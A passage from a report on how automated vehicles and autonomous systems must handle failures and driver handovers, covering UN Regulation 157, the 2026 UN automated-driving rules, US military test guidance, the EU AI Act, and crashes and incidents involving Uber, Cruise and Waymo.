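Regulators have to set rules before anyone has run an experiment like that. For example, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways, specifies how long a car must wait for its driver, how hard it should brake if nobody responds, and how it must check that the driver is available.

### Failure classes in UN Regulation 157

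The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a vehicle and control its speed for long periods without input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between opposing traffic. The original version limited them to 60 kilometres an hour. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 kilometres an hour, but a vehicle may exceed 60 only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

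The required response to a failure depends on its class.

| Class | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of the lane keeping system | One sensor stops working | The car issues a transition demand immediately and keeps driving while it waits |
| Severe failure of the lane keeping system | An electronic control unit fails | The car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre immediately |
| Severe vehicle failure | The brakes fail or a tyre suddenly loses pressure | The car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre immediately |

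Losing a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. Manufacturers declare which severe failures will make the car begin the manoeuvre at once. After a severe failure, the system may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still aim to let the driver take over safely. The regulation therefore has a preferred specification, a weaker one and a stated trigger, like the requirements proposed earlier for a Level 3 car. But the weaker specification sets no minimum warning time, so drivers are least protected in the failures that are hardest to handle.

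### From transition demand to standstill

Suppose the front radar fails while the driver is watching a film on the car's display.

| Time after the transition demand | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and stop the film |
| By 4 seconds | Escalate the warning and include vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and turn on the hazard lights |
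| Usually 13 seconds at the earliest | Begin any change of lane |
| At standstill | Switch the system off and stay put until someone moves the car manually |

During the manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may brake harder for a moment to get the driver's attention, or after a severe failure. The regulation treats braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre, which is meant to avoid an imminent collision.

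When an event is known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must issue the transition demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver does not respond. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared, so the demand must begin at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 kilometres an hour, the minimum is about 201 metres.

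Ten seconds is well above the average takeover times measured in simulators, and the car has to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. However, the regulation sets an earliest time for the manoeuvre to begin but no latest time. A car that waited 30 seconds could still comply with this clause, though the manufacturer would have to justify the delay under the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk. A silent failure is a bigger problem because the countdown starts only when the system detects the fault. The regulation requires continuous self-checks but sets no limit on how long they can take to find a fault.

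### Checking the driver

A car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also check that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. At least two such signs must each have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a distinctive warning, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

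A driver might fall asleep just after both signs have confirmed availability. If the car uses the full allowances of 30 and 15 seconds and then waits 10 more, it won't begin to stop until 55 seconds later. At 130 kilometres an hour, it will have travelled almost 2 kilometres by then. This may be harmless while the car is working properly, but if it fails during that time, the sleeping driver can't help.

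After a transition demand, a driver who takes hold of the wheel gets control only if the system confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A firm enough steering input can also override the system. The attentiveness check is stricter than the button press that some simulator studies count as a takeover, but a driver can look at the road without yet understanding what is happening on it.

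The regulation is less strict about where the car stops. It requires the "greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", including failures of the system itself. In the terms proposed by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, this is the attainable condition rather than the expected one. A car that can't find the shoulder because its sensor has failed may comply by stopping in its lane.

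### Track tests and documents

A technical service, an independent body that tests vehicles for the approval authority, assesses the system by inspecting the manufacturer's approach to safety and testing the car on a track and on public roads. The track tests in Annex 5 cover lane keeping, blocked lanes, following another vehicle, vehicles that cut in, and a vehicle ahead that moves aside to reveal an obstacle. The main text gives the limits for several of these situations.

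| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can | No collision, unless that vehicle had just cut in too closely |
| A stationary vehicle blocks the lane | A complete stop without a collision, at any speed the system allows |
| A pedestrian in clear view crosses at up to 5 kilometres an hour | No collision at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour |
| A slower vehicle cuts in | No collision if it leaves enough time |

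For a cut-in, the regulation defines "enough time" with a formula. If v is the difference in speed in metres per second, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than:

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for a short delay. With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The other vehicle must also hold a steady speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

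If the gap is smaller, the car may be unable to avoid a collision, but it must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy. This requires graceful degradation, since the system must keep doing what it can even when success is no longer guaranteed. The manufacturer demonstrates this behavior during the inspection of its safety approach, not in a dedicated track test.

The track scenarios mostly put a car with no faults in difficult traffic. Annex 4 requires the authority to simulate a failure in at least one unit of the system, but excludes tests of several simultaneous failures. Assessors judge much of the rest from the manufacturer's documents, including its list of severe failures, its strategies for handing over control after them, and its evidence that the driver monitoring works. A car could therefore gain approval without any outside tester freezing its lidar image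 or turning its radar by 2 degrees.

### The two UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both cover automated driving systems in general, and their technical content is largely the same. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the vehicles that Regulation 185 covers, which range from light four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries.

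Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, and that they recognise one another's approvals. The global regulation, by contrast, is a template that each country can choose to adopt. Eleven countries and the European Union voted for it, including China and the United States, and three countries abstained. Regulation 185 remains a draft until the United Nations' period for objections ends in late January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in about a month.

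Adoption has little immediate effect in the United States. NHTSA, the country's road safety regulator, asked for comments on the draft in January (*Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026) and is now updating its voluntary guidance, which is open for comment until July 2027. Meanwhile, states such as California and Texas have acted on their own after incidents.

The new rules distinguish two types of driving feature. An ADSF-1 feature relies on a fallback user, a person who must take over when asked, and an ADSF-2 feature doesn't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the software company AUTOCRYPT, describes the fallback for ADSF-1 features. The system must confirm that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

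Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle in that condition should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that ADSF-2 vehicles, like those of the other type, must aim to stop in a safe, legal place after leaving their operational design domain. Some participants had assumed that ADSF-2 vehicles could meet a lower standard. The drafting group had not fully explored how the two types' fallbacks might differ, so it recommended leaving an explanation out of the guidance until the next phase of work.

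The adopted text also leaves details of the handover open. In September and October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed several changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises:

- The warning should combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and escalate if the user is slow to respond.
- The user should be physically able to reach the controls, and should have responded appropriately to the transfer, before the system treats them as ready.
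- The vehicle should go to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a handover.
- The system should be able to take back control if the handover is becoming unsafe.

Regulation 157 already requires the first of these, with a deadline of 4 seconds. The newer rules cover many more vehicles but are less specific about how to warn a driver.

### The safety case and monitoring after release

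Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as the central requirement of the draft global regulation, which does not prescribe a fixed series of tests. A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

A safety case for a driverless taxi might include the claim that the vehicle comes to an acceptable stop after losing its front radar. The argument could be that the remaining sensors can find the shoulder and that the vehicle slows to suit their shorter range. The evidence might include 10,000 simulated failures, 300 track trials and a comparison of the two. An assessor could object that the simulator doesn't model heavy rain, or that every track trial had an empty shoulder. The manufacturer would then need more evidence or a narrower claim, such as one limited to dry weather.

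According to Sidley, the authority may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests in addition to the documents. It must also judge whether a simulation is credible enough to support the claim. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, meaning an organised way of finding and controlling hazards from design to the end of service.

After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, report significant safety events and equip each vehicle with a data recorder. Choosing warning signs that appear before anyone gets hurt is difficult. The European Commission tested two candidates on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in the SHRP2 dataset, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Both indicators are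 promising, but the recordings come from human drivers, and an automated car that reacts faster could follow more closely at the same risk.

A car can also pass both measures while causing trouble, for example by stopping at a safe distance from other vehicles but in front of a fire station. Monitoring therefore needs to cover what happens after a stop as well as the moments before a crash. Two proposals would address failures that a test of one working vehicle can miss. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the Commission has separately proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Britain has suggested possible requirements for how a vehicle behaves when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

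### Safety cases and common thresholds

In March, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

Flexible requirements have practical advantages. A 10-second wait for the driver to take over makes sense in a motorway car but not in a taxi without a steering wheel. Fixed limits can also become outdated. Regulation 157 had to be amended to raise its speed limit from 60 to 130 kilometres an hour. If engineers know the test scenarios in advance, they may tune a car to pass them without making it safer in other situations.

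AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, supported the draft's focus on performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. Industry groups for carmakers and suppliers also praised the flexibility of safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs, though their members have a commercial interest in that flexibility. Support for performance-based rules is compatible with thresholds. For example, "Stop without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared" is a performance requirement because it leaves the design to the manufacturer, but it also sets a limit that a car can fail to meet.

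Without common thresholds, manufacturers can set different standards. The new rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but draft guidance asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply that standard. One manufacturer might accept a fallback that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and another might accept one failure in 100. Both could present well-organised arguments, and a buyer would have no simple way to compare them.

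Under mutual recognition, if one authority accepts weak evidence, its approval can still be valid in other countries that apply Regulation 185. Differences between authorities may also be hard to see, because outsiders can check a published limit more easily than a long technical argument. Britain has identified requirements in the regulation without specific assessment provisions, as well as assessment provisions without a matching requirement, so two careful assessors could examine different things.

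China has told the other governments that its regulation builds on the global draft but adds more detailed provisions. This suggests that when an international text leaves out thresholds, countries may set them in national rules instead, where they can differ.

Safety cases and common minimum requirements can work together, and Regulation 157 already combines them. Safety cases are useful for deciding which hazards matter for a particular vehicle, because no regulator can list every hazard. Common minimums make more sense for things that vary little between manufacturers, such as how soon a warning must escalate or how hard a car may brake when another vehicle is following it. The new rules include some numerical thresholds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment to the global regulation set a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared in an annex table that covers fallback.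 More numerical thresholds for fallback would still leave manufacturers free to choose their sensors, software and stopping strategy.

### Unsafe stops that need no report

The SAE comment of April 2026 concerned guidance on when manufacturers must report a "failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out that the regulation doesn't require a report when a vehicle stops in an unsafe place, or when it comes into conflict with other traffic on the way but still completes its stop.

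Suppose a driverless car loses a sensor and stops just beyond the top of a hill. Three drivers swerve around it before a recovery crew arrives, and nobody is hurt. The car has reached a mitigated risk condition, so on SAE's reading the stop isn't reportable under this heading. If a fourth driver hits the car, the manufacturer may have to report the collision as a safety event, but the authority would then learn about the dangerous stopping place only after a crash.

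The final negotiations did not close this gap. Governments amended the fallback requirements before adoption in June, but the experts were still discussing stop locations in July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts removed wording about the chosen stop location from the proposed guidance and agreed to revisit cases where the location might have contributed to a collision. They also added an example of a reportable failure, in which the system doesn't reach a safe state as described in the manufacturer's safety case.

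That addition helps only if the safety case is specific. If the documented response is to leave the traffic lanes whenever a shoulder is available, stopping in a lane beside an empty shoulder departs from it and should be reportable. But almost any stop complies if the documented response is only to stop. An assessor can therefore improve later reporting by refusing to approve a vague description.

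Agreed descriptions of stops would help, although defining an unsafe stop too broadly could flood authorities with reports of harmless ones. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) offers a common vocabulary for describing stops. A rule could require a report whenever a vehicle stands in a live traffic lane for more than a set number of minutes, even if nothing hits it.

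The guidance isn't final either. Governments may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). In September, Britain still listed open questions about the mitigated risk condition, including how to define it and what a manufacturer must do once a vehicle reaches it.

### Tests of US military systems

Military testers face a wider range of machines and environments, so a single set of scenarios would be of limited use. The US Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook instead recommends methods that each programme can adapt. One is failure-path testing, which tracks what a system does after something goes wrong. The guidebook lists graceful degradation among the properties these tests should verify.

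Testers could jam the signal of a cargo drone that uses satellite navigation and check whether the drone notices, switches to its other sensors, reports the problem and adjusts its route. They could then degrade the other sensors too and check whether the drone lands before it loses track of its position. A drone that handles the first loss well may still fail after the second. Regulation 157's minimum check, which involves one faulty unit, would not cover that second loss.

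The guidebook also covers methods for testing people and autonomous machines as teams, but describes the measures for such teams as immature. Mission results alone can be misleading. If an operator and a drone together find 18 of 20 stranded vehicles, the drone may have worked well throughout, or the operator may have corrected it a dozen times. In the second case, the team could fail when the operator has two drones to supervise. Testers can count corrections, but without established measures it is hard to say what score a team needs to be ready for service.

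Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's binding policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must be able to understand the system's status and know how to activate and deactivate it. Weapons must undergo realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt to them.

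The directive also requires a fallback. A weapon should complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Testers can check this by moving a target outside the permitted area, or by cutting the radio link just as the weapon needs operator input. Without the link, the weapon should end the engagement.

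The guidebook's methods could produce evidence for these requirements, but they can't establish how much human judgment is "appropriate", which under the directive depends on the weapon and its use. An operator who approves 50 targets in a minute may formally be in control but have little time to judge any of them. A stricter test would present targets at a realistic pace, include some wrong ones, and count how many of those the operator rejects.

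Ending an engagement can be more dangerous than continuing it. If a ship's automatic defences shut down while a missile is approaching, the crew loses its protection. The acceptable fallback depends on which failure would do more harm.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice problems, reject its output, and stop it in a safe state.

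These duties cover both properties discussed here, but they contain no equivalent of the 4-second escalation or the 10-second wait. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants can be high-risk under the Act, and its stop button might work perfectly but leave half the rejection letters sent. To test Article 14, someone would have to decide what counts as a safe state for that agent and then press the button while it is partway through a task. They would also have to check whether the person overseeing the agent notices a wrong ranking, because the Act specifically mentions people's tendency to rely too much on automated output.

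The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. For road vehicles, it doesn't impose these duties directly but requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes rules for approving vehicles. Those rules include *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) on fully automated vehicles, which the Commission amended in March 2026.

The application dates have also changed. The original Act would have applied most high-risk duties from August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The amending law has since entered into force, according to a headline on ERTICO's transport news page *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Companies should therefore plan around the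 dates in the amended Act, not those in the original Act or the proposal.

### What a passed official test establishes

A pass under Regulation 157 shows that a representative vehicle met stated limits in the situations assessors tested, and that the manufacturer satisfied them about situations they did not test. This evidence is useful because every manufacturer faces the same limits. The limits also make some failures unambiguous. For example, a car that waits 6 seconds to escalate its warning does not comply, even if the manufacturer has a good explanation for the delay.

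Passing the test doesn't establish how often the car will fail. If an assessor triggered ten transition demands and the car handled them all correctly, the calculation behind the rule of three would support only the claim that it fails less than about 26% of the time. The approval also applies only to a particular vehicle type with identified software, so evidence from before a software update may not hold after it.

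Under the 2026 rules, approval will mean that an authority has accepted the manufacturer's argument. This could be stronger evidence than a short series of track tests if the assessors are skilled, demand their own fault trials and look for conditions the manufacturer left out, but weaker if they mainly check that the documents are complete. The certificate alone won't show how thorough the assessment was, so anyone comparing two approved vehicles would need to know what the assessors tested themselves.

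*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the new rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". The rules rely on reports from road use to correct mistakes made at approval. Until dangerous stops must be reported even when nobody crashes, authorities will have to learn about many of them from police officers, fire crews and other drivers.

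## What deployed vehicles have shown

Police officers, fire crews and other drivers have supplied much of the public evidence on how automated vehicles behave when something goes wrong. Two crashes also led to detailed investigations, and in each crash a company had relied on an assumption it could have tested beforehand.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds before the crash, and the times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

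| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent and leaves the response to the operator |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

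The car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour. The system had tracked her throughout, but it also classified her as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. By the time it detected the danger, it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency if that would only make the crash less severe. Such braking could still reduce the impact speed. With the delivery van's half-second delay and braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 18 metres per second and 1.2 seconds from impact would slow to about 12 metres per second. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving.

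Safety therefore depended on the operator watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). A camera in the car filmed the operator, but Uber rarely checked the footage.

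Uber could have used footage from that camera to test the assumption. If an operator looks at a phone for a tenth of a shift, 30 randomly chosen moments of footage have about a 96% chance of including at least one such glance. A test on a closed track would be more direct. After an uneventful hour, a soft dummy crosses the road with the automated system set not to respond, and testers record whether the operator brakes in time. Repeating this with a range of operators would have given Uber an estimate of how often the operator, its only safeguard, failed.

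Uber later restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and re-enabled Volvo's automatic braking. It also told investigators that its new software would have started braking for the woman more than four seconds before impact. The software change addresses a particular failure of perception, while the other measures also help when the software fails in new ways.

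### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the lane of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again with her underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from legal and technical reports that Cruise commissioned. The car's software mistook the collision for a side impact and began a minimal risk manoeuvre, a fallback to get the car out of the traffic lane. The car dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour, which made her injuries worse. Her body resisted the movement and made a wheel spin, which triggered a second layer of degradation that slowed the car to a stop. Otherwise the car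 might have continued for up to 30 metres.

The technical investigation identified no hardware or software failure, so a test campaign that injected only sensor faults and processor crashes could have missed the problem. The specification was based on the wrong assumptions that the system would correctly identify what the car had hit, and that leaving the lane immediately after a collision was safer than staying put. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

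Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should locate everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. He also recommends a brief wait for remote assistance. A track test could check both. Engineers would place a dummy partly under the front bumper, where the car's body blocks its lidar, and trigger the collision response. The car would fail if it moved before it or a remote assistant had located the dummy. Engineers would then repeat the test with the dummy beside a wheel, on the bonnet, and fully underneath the car.

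Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical", but the post-collision test doesn't depend on how the person got there. A cyclist who falls in front of the car could end up in the same position, so the test covers many crashes that engineers couldn't list individually.

The control room also needed testing. The remote assistants could see and hear that the car had hit someone, yet Cruise first recorded the event as a minor collision. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, though a bystander did. A drill could show assistants the same video during an ordinary shift and measure how long they take to call an ambulance and report that someone is trapped.

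A short wait in the lane is easy to justify when someone may be under the car. But a general policy of waiting for remote assistance works only if an operator is free to answer.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operated about 1,000 vehicles in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

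Waymo designs its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a vehicle first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many vehicles requested confirmation at once that a backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting vehicles added to the congestion.

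Some vehicles stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle, so drivers had to swerve around them. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned Waymo's chief executive to get them off the road. Waymo suspended service that evening, directed its vehicles to park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Tow-truck operators reported spending hours moving Waymos before service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

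At first, outside experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network and left the vehicles without remote assistance. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the vehicles might instead have rejected the assistants' advice as unsafe, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular vehicles first. Answering requests strictly in order of arrival would then waste time on vehicles that couldn't move.

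Waymo's explanation three days later supports the idea of an overloaded queue. It doesn't rule out lost connections as a further cause, and Waymo gave no figures for requests, staff or waiting times.

Philip Koopman, who wrote the analysis of the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the vehicles' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many robotaxis at once. In his view, the company should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when stopped robotaxis could block roads that rescuers need.

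Waymo and Koopman largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether Waymo should have been ready. Waymo emphasised how unusual the outage was, with the city advising residents to stay at home and police directing traffic by hand. Critics considered a blackout foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal regulator NHTSA, told Axios that "California loses power all the time."

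The critics have the stronger case on this point. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, found that they worked in smaller outages, and then expanded its fleet. It therefore knew that vehicles sent these requests at traffic lights without power, and could have estimated how many a citywide outage would produce. San Francisco officials had also reported dozens of stalled robotaxis before California approved commercial service in August 2023.

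The 7,000 successful crossings are evidence that the vehicles could usually handle a dark signal, but Waymo didn't publish the number of failed or badly delayed attempts. If one attempt in 100 left a vehicle stuck, there would have been about 70 stuck vehicles. A few dozen could badly disrupt a city if they stopped at major junctions.

The blackout also raised the question of whether the vehicles qualify as Level 4. A Level 4 vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Smith says that if a vehicle awaiting assistance simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, Level 3 is arguably the better label. For four years he has pressed SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

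### How a backlog grows

Remote assistance can quickly become overloaded. Suppose a company has 20 assistants for 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle makes one request an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering the requests would take 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about 8 people busy, so the company would appear to have plenty of spare capacity.

During a blackout, each vehicle makes six requests an hour, so the fleet makes 6,000 and needs 50 assistants to keep up. Twenty assistants can answer only 2,400 an hour, so they fall behind by 3,600 requests every hour.

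In practice the backlog grows more slowly, because a waiting vehicle isn't reaching new junctions and so sends fewer new requests. If W vehicles are stopped for assistance, only the other 1,000 − W generate requests. The backlog levels off when new requests match the number that staff can answer:

6 × (1,000 − W) = 2,400

W = 600

On average, 380 vehicles would be stopped after 10 minutes and 570 after half an hour. The number would never rise much above 600, but only because most of the fleet would already be stopped. Each request would take about 15 minutes to resolve. A company that watched only the length of its queue might mistake the levelling-off for recovery.

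The table compares several combinations of staff and requests. The number of stopped vehicles includes those that an assistant is helping.

| Staff | Requests an hour from each moving vehicle | Vehicles stopped | Average time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | About 8 | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 3 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 40 | 6 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |

Halving the requests reduces the number of stopped vehicles as much as doubling the staff, although each stop lasts longer than it would with the extra staff. The time each answer takes matters just as much. If gridlock makes each case take a minute instead of 30 seconds, 20 assistants can answer only 1,200 requests an hour, and 800 of the 1,000 vehicles are stopped.

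The calculation assumes that every request leads to a stop and that an answer always frees the vehicle. A vehicle boxed in by others would stay put even after staff answered, so the true number could be higher. Vehicles that keep moving while they wait for an answer would lower the number.

Testing vehicles one at a time would not reveal this surge, because the failures are dependent. To test for it, a company could send its control room simulated requests at six times the normal rate, without warning the staff, and measure how many vehicles wait more than a minute. The drill should also test whether the company pauses the service before the roads fill up. A useful rule would set the trigger for a pause in advance, for example as soon as 5% of the fleet has waited more than two minutes.

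### Waymo's changes after the blackout

Waymo began giving its vehicles more information about regional power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, coordinate more closely with the mayor's staff and update its training for emergency crews. It had already trained more than 25,000 emergency workers.

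Fewer confirmation requests should shorten queues in the next blackout, but they also mean fewer human checks at junctions where police may be directing traffic. Waymo could test whether this makes crossings less safe by recording the choice each vehicle would have made without confirmation and comparing it with the assistant's answer. If assistants overruled the vehicle once in 10,000 requests, most of the checks were probably unnecessary, but removing them would be much harder to justify if the rate were one in 50.

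The update also addresses a particular cause of the surge, but an earthquake or a flood could prompt thousands of requests for other reasons. Axios reports that Koopman recommended mock disaster drills with city officials, which would test the company's response whatever the cause. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have called for planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and too few crews to retrieve vehicles. Retrieval crews are also limited, so their capacity needs its own test. If 100 vehicles need towing and 10 crews can each move two an hour, clearing them takes five hours.

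### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo vehicles repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that construction crews had closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to early July, and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the later recall notice.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, vehicles pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones |
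| 18 May | Seven vehicles drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs a software remedy on its driverless vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents occur |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software again |
| 9 November | Three vehicles enter lanes closed off with cones |
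| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless vehicles from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two new recalls |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and had two stated causes. Sometimes the system didn't recognise the construction zone, and at other times it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Engineers can test recognition with many arrangements of cones, signs and lighting. To test the priorities, they have to present two hazards at once, for example by having a lorry drift towards the vehicle while the only free space is a closed lane. A vehicle that always avoids closed lanes on an empty track could still fail this test.

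The remedy changed the vehicles' recognition and priorities, slowed vehicles that might be in a construction zone, and made more remote assistance available if a vehicle entered one. The autumn incidents show that it didn't solve the problem, but whether it helped is unclear because the number of closures that the vehicles passed safely isn't public. Eleven entries would be a failure rate of 1% if there were 1,100 encounters, but 0.01% if there were 110,000.

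On 5 November, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless vehicles in the state, called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. That is weak reassurance, because whether anyone gets hurt in a closed lane depends largely on where the workers are.

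California's ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides the same day in all its markets (the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin). ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. The ban lasts until the company demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV wants proof that the vehicles can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, but the DMV has given no timetable.

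Waymo degraded gracefully as a company when it withdrew from freeways, giving up a function it couldn't perform safely while still running on city streets. It took a similar approach to flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes vehicles that, on faster roads, might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Narrowing the operational design domain this way can protect people while engineers look for a lasting repair, provided the vehicle can tell when it is reaching the new limits.

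### Police directions and emergency crews

On 6 November, the day after the construction-zone incident near Burlingame, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on a freeway in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold vehicles back, usually so that crews can clear the road ahead. A Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

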